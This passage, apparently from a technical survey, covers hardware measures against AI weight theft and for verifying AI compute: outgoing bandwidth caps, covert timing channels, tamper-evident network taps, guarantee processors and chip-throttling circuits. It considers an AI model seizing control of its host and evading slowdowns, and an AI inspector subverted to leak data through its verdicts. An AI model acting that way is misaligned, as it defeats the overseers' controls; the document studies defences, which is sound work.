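Real caps would have to be higher to allow for busy hours. The results also depend on the text. The 3% figure comes from answers to mathematics and programming problems. On real chatbot conversations, a general-purpose model reached only 18%, and tuning it to particular subjects improved this to 9%.

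The paper's main method goes further, sending only ten bits. A small model outside the data centre attempts the problem and generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, which the large model answers. Only the answers have to leave, because a copy of the small model inside the data centre can reproduce the questions. Depending on the benchmark, the small model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had got wrong and the large model had got right. Much of this improvement came from the extra thinking. On one set of school mathematics problems, the small model corrected 23% of these errors with the large model's answers and 19% when it answered its own questions. The post says the method isn't ready for production.

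The compressor can be ordinary software, because the cap doesn't rely on it. If an attacker takes over the compressor and sends weights instead of compressed text, the circuit still counts those bits toward the cap. The program that decompresses the text outside is more exposed to attack, since it reads whatever a compromised data centre sends.

### What is proposed and what is installed

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed written requirement for such a cap. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level in a scheme that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. It is meant to withstand an operation by a leading state, which the draft compares to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The task force behind the draft wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

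The draft puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas inside a network that has no outside connections. It calls for a physical limit on the data leaving each enclave, which should prevent theft of the weights even if every attempt goes undetected. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. That could make training one model across several sites infeasible, because the sites would normally exchange huge amounts of data constantly.

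Thiergart and colleagues state that the limit assumes the weights are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. If they aren't, the owner needs other controls. The assumption is more plausible for the draft's main example, a company that uses AI to do its own research, than for a public chatbot. Such a company can process results inside the enclave, discard the model's intermediate reasoning and send out only the conclusions. The draft leaves the actual speed limits open. It calls for hardware enforcement but doesn't require a fixed circuit, so a programmable network device might qualify.

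RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a whole building designed around similar ideas. It would run finished models but not train them. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connected by data diodes and formally verified communication protocols. In RAND's "concept-to-circuit" method, designers start from what the building must do, include only the features needed for that, and apply formal methods to the components that need the most assurance.

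The slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, by Steve Comer of RAND and William Young (2026), show how this kind of pruning works. Comer and Young listed the steps in a data centre's work, cut the unnecessary ones, defined how each remaining controller must behave, and repeated the process. The result was a service that tolerates delays, runs fixed software, has no networking and needs few people on site. They concluded that adding controls to general-purpose equipment has "limited upside".

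A diode controls the direction of data but not the amount. A model has to send out its answers, and its weights could leave by the same route. An outgoing diode therefore still needs a limit on how much data passes through it, or a check on the content. RAND says companies could build these centres with proven technology, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. It recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their limited connections and fixed software would not suit most businesses.

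At least one company limits outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported "preliminary" controls on the bandwidth leaving the systems that hold its weights, and called them more experimental than its other new measures. Anthropic expected the limits to fall over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being detected. Setting up the controls had already required the company to learn how data left its systems, which helped its monitoring. Anthropic did not describe the controls as fixed hardware, and the Level 3 protections were not designed to stop the most capable state attackers, which the SL5 draft addresses.

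### Covert channels and regular traffic

Like the Sentry, a circuit that counts bits misses information encoded in the timing of packets. The useful question about such a covert channel is how much it can carry:

- Total leak = Bits per second × Seconds

Suppose a 1-megabit link carries about 1,950 packets of 64 bytes each second, and an observer can distinguish 16 different delays. Each delay conveys four bits, so the timing adds at most 7,800 bits a second, less than 1% of the cap. Stealing a terabyte this way would take more than 30 years, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take about 33 milliseconds. An owner therefore has to close this channel to protect keys, but not to protect weights.

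*IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) describes a device that stops traffic patterns from leaking information. It sends encrypted packets of a fixed size at fixed intervals, and sends dummy packets when the computer has nothing to send, so an eavesdropper sees the same stream of random-looking data whatever the computer does. Fine-tuning two open language models took 2.1% to 4.1% longer with the device. The device is a network card with its own processor and software, so it is a programmable monitor rather than a fixed-function one.

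A fixed circuit could do the timing part of this work with a clock and a switch that selects either the next waiting packet or a dummy. Encrypting the packets so that the two look alike would take far more logic. The slow wire described earlier removes timing signals as well, because its output can change only when its own clock ticks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies a gateway that would also erase analogue signals and data hidden in packet headers, as part of a scheme for recording traffic as evidence.

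Regular traffic protects against an eavesdropper but not against a dishonest recipient. A thief who is a customer can decrypt the answers and read whatever the model's computer has hidden in the choice of words, and only the cap limits this leak.

Neither measure affects signals that never reach the wire, such as radio emissions, so the SL5 draft also calls for shielded racks and power conditioning.

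### What a cap misses

A bandwidth cap protects only large secrets. Some of an AI company's most valuable secrets fit on a page, and at 1 megabit per second, a page of 3,000 characters takes 24 milliseconds to send. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that someone can pass on certain research methods in a brief conversation or by letting another person see a screen.

Some weights are small too. A company may run a public model with a private adapter, a small file of adjustments that suits the model to the company's work. The post on text compression estimates that a team of about 20 people sends out 0.7 gigabytes a day, while an adapter takes up 10 to 200 megabytes. A cap that let the team work normally would delay the theft of the adapter by 20 minutes to 8 hours.

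An intruder could bypass the network by carrying the weights out on a thumb drive, and Greenblatt's proposal makes an exception for this case. The SL5 draft creates an official route that also bypasses the network, because it sends large transfers on physical media. Guards and procedures, rather than the circuit, have to protect these transfers. The draft requires two people to be present in the protected areas and two to authorise critical operations on the weights.

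The cap on outgoing data also does not filter answers by their content. A few kilobytes can hold instructions for making a weapon or a command that sabotages another computer. A rival can also become a customer, collect answers over several months and train its own model on them without exceeding the limit.

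## Checking how AI chips are used: fixed network taps and programmable guarantee processors

A cap on outgoing data limits how much can leave an AI data centre, but it gives outsiders no evidence of what the chips inside are doing. A regulator may want that evidence, and so may a state that has signed an agreement with a rival. Such an agreement might require each side to run only approved models and never use them for fraud or weapons work. The data centre's operator can't simply open its records, because they contain customers' data and the models' weights. In the hardest case, the operator and the verifier (the party that wants the evidence) are rival states, each working with all its domestic companies, and neither trusts the other's chips.

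Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes fixed circuits that record traffic and separate computers that later examine samples of it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a programmable processor, placed beside the AI chips, that can check compliance with rules while the chips work. The main disagreement is whether rivals can ever trust the same processor.

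### Electronics for inspecting warheads

Nuclear inspectors have struggled with this question for decades. Before a state dismantles a warhead, an inspector wants to confirm that it is real. Measuring its radiation would confirm this but also reveal design secrets. Engineers have tried to build an "information barrier", a machine that measures the radiation and shows only a green or a red light. If the inspector builds the machine, the host may fear a hidden memory or transmitter. If the host builds it, the inspector can't rely on the result, because the host could "design a machine that always gives you a green light", as Alexander Glaser of Princeton University told Princeton Engineering in *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019).

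Cankaya cites two attempts, TRIS and CIVET. TRIS used custom hardware for one operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and gave inspectors only a yes-or-no result. But *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reported that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted system, because it is hard to show that a machine has no hidden switches.

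Their own prototype used an Apple IIe, a home computer whose 6502 processor has only about 4,200 transistors. It detected subtle differences between radiation signatures in two to three minutes. The 6502 runs programs, so the argument for trusting it rests on its small size and age. Glaser (2018) reasoned in *Hardware Security at the Limit* that people who designed a chip long before anyone imagined this use are unlikely to have hidden a switch for it. The parties would still have to check that nobody had replaced the old chip with an altered copy.

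Others looked for cheaper or simpler machines. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes an information barrier built on a small modern computer and meant for research, not for real inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* reports a method that protects the warhead's secrets physically, without electronics or software.

In Cankaya's reading of this history, researchers failed to build mutually trusted electronics, except for extremely minimal chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". In Cankaya's design, each side can therefore use its own chips, and the only components both sides must trust contain no logic.

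### One request through a network tap

A network tap copies or intercepts the data on a link. Cankaya places taps on the links between AI servers and the outside world, and wants them to be non-programmable because an untrusted party chooses their input, as with a guard between two networks. Each tap's circuit reads only the outer layers of each packet, which show where the packet is going. It hashes the contents without interpreting them and sends the verifier only the hash. The hash commits the operator to that data, since nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash.

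Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to translate a letter.

1. The letter enters the data centre and the translation leaves, mixed with file transfers, administrators' sessions and other customers' requests. The tap does not single it out.
2. The tap hashes the contents of the packets in groups. One hash may cover half the letter and part of somebody else's request.
3. The hashes leave through an optical fibre, and both parties store them and note when they arrived.
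4. The operator recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, which states which hashes cover the translation.
5. Months later, the verifier happens to pick these hashes as a random sample. The request for an audit passes through a data diode into an isolated group of computers inside the operator's data centre.
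6. The operator gives those computers the original traffic, the manifest entries and the details needed to repeat the work, such as the model's weights and the software versions.
7. Computers trusted by the operator, the verifier and a third party each check the hashes, reassemble the letter and run the model again. If the translation matches, other software judges whether the agreement allowed that model and that use.
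8. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree that nothing is wrong, they may release only the hashes they checked.

If the operator can't supply data that matches a hash, it fails the audit. A translation that doesn't match is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a lie or a technical fault. If the three groups of computers produce different results, they release nothing and the parties investigate. Cankaya doesn't specify the procedure for these investigations, though the agreement may depend on it. A cheating state could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every malfunction as cheating.

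The verifier can learn a lot from a small sample. If a fraction *p* of the work breaks the rules and the verifier checks *n* random pieces of it, then:

- P(finding at least one violation) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of exposing violations that make up 1% of the work, and a sample of 3,000 does the same for 0.1%. These sample sizes barely depend on the size of the data centre. But in Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% is 17 million requests. Sampling can therefore deter a large secret programme, but would almost certainly miss one dangerous answer. These figures also assume that the audit recognises every violation in the sample. If it recognises only half, the verifier needs a sample about twice as large.

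### Splitters that both sides can inspect

The verifier's tap reads confidential data inside the operator's building, so the operator must be sure that only hashes come out. An optical splitter provides this assurance. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light passes from one into the other. It has no logic that could hide a malicious function, and both parties can inspect it under a microscope.

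A splitter on the tap's output gives the operator an exact copy of everything the tap sends. Each group of packets has only one correct hash, so the tap can't hide a message in its choice of output. It could still hide one in the timing or colour of the light, so the operator's own equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends it on at times that the tap can't control. The operator could use this equipment to change the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy to the verifier's equipment for comparison. A malicious tap could still leak one bit by deliberately sending a wrong hash, so the parties have to agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

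The operator can also hide messages in packet headers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that some header fields have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack the connection. Whoever chooses those fields can use them to send secrets. Their gateway therefore replaces the fields with numbers from a digital coin flip between the operator and the verifier. Each side commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them with XOR, which outputs 1 wherever two bits differ. If the operator's bits are 0110 and the verifier's are 1011, the result is 1101. Neither side can change its number after learning the other's, so the result is random if at least one side is honest. Both sides can then check, through splitters, that the gateway used it.

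Some hidden channels remain. The operator could pretend that chips had failed and encode a message in where answers broke off, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day from 200,000 chips. The operator could send much more through the choice of words in a model's answers. AI chips may add the same numbers in different orders, and rounding then makes the results differ slightly. An audit that tolerates these differences lets the operator hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At 2,000 tokens a second from each of 200,000 chips, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a terabyte in under three days.

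The remedy is to repeat the calculation exactly. The operator would have to record everything that affects the order of the additions, including how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated exact repetition in software for one small model. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, an April 2026 research note, Cankaya roughly estimates the remaining hidden traffic at 100 bits a second. That estimate can hold only if exact repetition prevents almost all hidden traffic through the model's answers.

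A related design in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* measures how well a permitted calculation predicts each token of a sampled answer, rather than requiring the calculation to repeat the answer exactly. Better predictions leave less room for a hidden message.

### Costs and unbuilt parts

The hardware for the outer links looks cheap. The research note starts with a group of 256 chips that produces 385,000 tokens a second. Chatbots often send each token separately, in about 250 bytes that are mostly packaging, so the group sends 0.77 gigabits a second. A data centre with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya multiplies this by 100 as a precaution and estimates that the links would need 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 in total. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost about $9.3 billion,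 roughly 10,000 times as much.

| Links with taps | Estimated cost, as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|
| Between the data centre and the outside world | About 0.01% |
| Between the chips and storage | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Between groups of AI chips | 0.2% to 1.5% |

The $885,000 covers only parts, not the guards, the audit computers or the storage of old traffic. At 600 gigabits a second, the operator would have to keep about 6.5 petabytes a day, though the repetitive packaging should compress very well. Traffic between the chips is too heavy for the taps to capture completely, so they would take random samples. Inside a rack, this traffic often travels over copper, which a glass splitter can't tap. Monitoring copper would need help from the makers of the networking chips and at least a year of preparation.

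Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 FPGA-based devices to copy and timestamp traffic at its Frankfurt site, partly because European rules require precise trading records. This shows that such devices can keep up with fast links. It is weaker evidence that they are secure, since the exchange could choose a supplier it trusted and didn't have to defend its taps against a state that controlled the building.

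Nobody has yet built the complete system. A Python simulation of the gateway handled 39 megabits a second, less than a thousandth of the speed of a single 100-gigabit link. Cankaya notes that nobody has hardwired an "active warden", the part that rewrites headers and timing, into an FPGA. The warden must store about 200 bytes for each connection, or 320 million bits for 200,000 open connections, so no tester could try all its states. Cankaya and colleagues expect the warden would probably run as software at many points in the data centre. At least in that version, the term "non-programmable" therefore fits the hashing circuit much better than the whole gateway.

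The parties also have to settle more basic engineering questions, including how many packets each hash covers, how to install and power the taps, and how a tap can raise an alarm that neither side can suppress. A splitter weakens the light, and engineers don't know whether the fastest internal links can tolerate the loss. Guards and sensors have to prevent the operator from bypassing the taps by radio or through the power lines. The taps provide no evidence about a secret data centre where none are installed.

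### A programmable processor with the AI chips

Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, which would put one or more AI chips in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor". In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chips passes through this processor. It could count the calculations in a training run and sign a statement that the total stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing how the developer trained the model. It could also stop a forbidden run.

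The first technical requirement that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) list in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* is that the system can run general-purpose logic. They explain that both the technology and its risks will change, so any fixed set of rules would become outdated. The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner, a group of states or someone in between. For example, they suggest that the processor could stop the AI chip unless it received a firmware update every three months.

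Systems that use taps also need flexible rules, so Cankaya's audit computers are programmable, but they are in a guarded room and work on old records. The strongest argument for flexHEG is that it can prevent a violation, whereas taps only provide evidence afterwards. Petrie and colleagues have in mind terrorists who don't fear punishment and states powerful enough to resist it.

Prevention requires a great deal of trust in one device. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 cores on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so it would need about 1/192 of that chip's computing power. That is far more powerful than any processor that both sides have accepted for inspecting warheads. To build trust in the processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design, comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips, or running the same instructions on processors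 from several manufacturers. Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to building processors that two rival states can both trust.

| | Network taps and audits | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | After the work | Before, during or after the work |
| How the rules change | New audit software | An authorised firmware update |
| What both sides must trust | Splitters, the isolation of the building and the comparison of results | The processor's design and manufacture, the enclosure and the update process |
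| What defeats it | A route around the taps, or a flaw shared by the audit computers | A flaw in the processor, a broken enclosure or a misused update |

The enclosure is another weak point. Sensors would detect an attempt to open it, and the device could then erase its keys or destroy the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now. Against a state, flexHEG chips might therefore need regular inspections or guards, which would remove part of their advantage over taps.

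The update process also gives power to whoever approves the updates. Suppose three states must all approve each update, and chips stop working after three months without one. Any of the three could then shut down everyone's chips by refusing approval. If two approvals are enough, two states can impose a rule on the third. A permanent list of allowed work, which no update could forbid, would reduce this danger, and Petrie and colleagues include such a list among their possible baseline rules.

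Taps seem better for an agreement that needs only evidence, because they don't depend on solving the problem that the warhead inspectors couldn't solve. An agreement that has to stop a forbidden training run needs some control over the chips themselves. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of design to displace older chips in frontier work. Replacing only the network card, which connects the chips to the rest of the data centre, would be quicker.

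### Circuits that slow an AI chip

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), Princeton researchers Ma and Forzani proposed four circuits that slow a chip's memory system regardless of what the chip is computing. They consider an AI model that has gained broad control of its host computer and may be dangerous, and they chose to slow the chip because shutting it down would also stop harmless work. The first circuit reduces the usable size of a large shared cache, the second delays requests to that cache, and the third limits how often the cache can respond, using a token bucket like the one on an outgoing network link. The fourth reduces how many parts of a smaller memory in each core the chip can use at once.

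The researchers tested these circuits in a simulation of Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI. The table shows the loss of speed with one eighth of the normal resources or eight times the normal delay. A flip-flop stores one bit.

| What the circuit limits | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when writing an answer | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the shared cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
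| Delay of the shared cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Response rate of the shared cache | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Access to memory in each core | 63% | 17% | 0 |

According to the paper, each circuit needs fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, which is negligible for a GPU. No single circuit slows both kinds of work by 80%, so a chip would need at least two. The cache-size limit takes about 80,000 clock cycles to have its full effect, or 57 microseconds at the A100's normal speed. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake. Six ordinary GPU programs generally slowed much less than the AI work, although one physics simulation also depended heavily on the memory in each core.

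With an 80% loss, the same work takes five times as long. This gives people time to investigate, but a patient attacker can wait, and one with access to other chips can move the work there. Ma and Forzani argue that a model could gain little by rewriting its own software, because the programs they tested already adapt to limited memory. If it switched to a smaller model to regain speed, it would become less capable, which is the effect the circuit is meant to have.

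Ma and Forzani leave it to a separate detector to decide when the circuits act. The detector could be on the chip or operated by a trusted authority that sends a signed command. Detection on the chip would depend on progress in understanding what happens inside AI models. A command from outside needs a signature check. If the chip runs at full speed until the command arrives, an attacker can defeat the protection by blocking the command. A fail-safe design, like CERN's interlock, would keep the chip slow unless it regularly received signed permission.

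### Who judges the meaning

Neither the hashing circuit nor the throttle could enforce a rule such as "never help to make a weapon", because whether an answer breaks that rule depends on the answer's meaning and context. The same chemistry might be harmless in a school lesson and dangerous in another conversation. Both designs therefore give the circuit a task that doesn't require interpreting the content. The tap hashes every packet, and the throttle carries out every valid command. Programmable systems evaluate the content, and people can correct or replace these systems when they make mistakes.

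This division helps most when the judgement can be made later. The hashes fix the evidence in advance, so the verifier can re-examine old traffic with better software, and a cheating operator has to guess what future software could detect. A throttle has to act on the detector's judgement quickly. A false alarm makes the circuit slow honest work, and the circuit does nothing if the detector misses a real danger.

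The judge may itself be an AI model, and the data it examines may contain text written to mislead it. Cankaya cites a system in which an AI inspector reads private files but can return only one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error. Each answer can still carry two bits, so an attacker who controlled the inspector could leak a short key over many verdicts. Comparing the verdicts of the three parties' computers makes this much harder, because the attacker would have to control all three in the same way. The comparison is simple enough for a fixed circuit:

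- Release = (Verdict A = Verdict B) AND (Verdict B = Verdict C)
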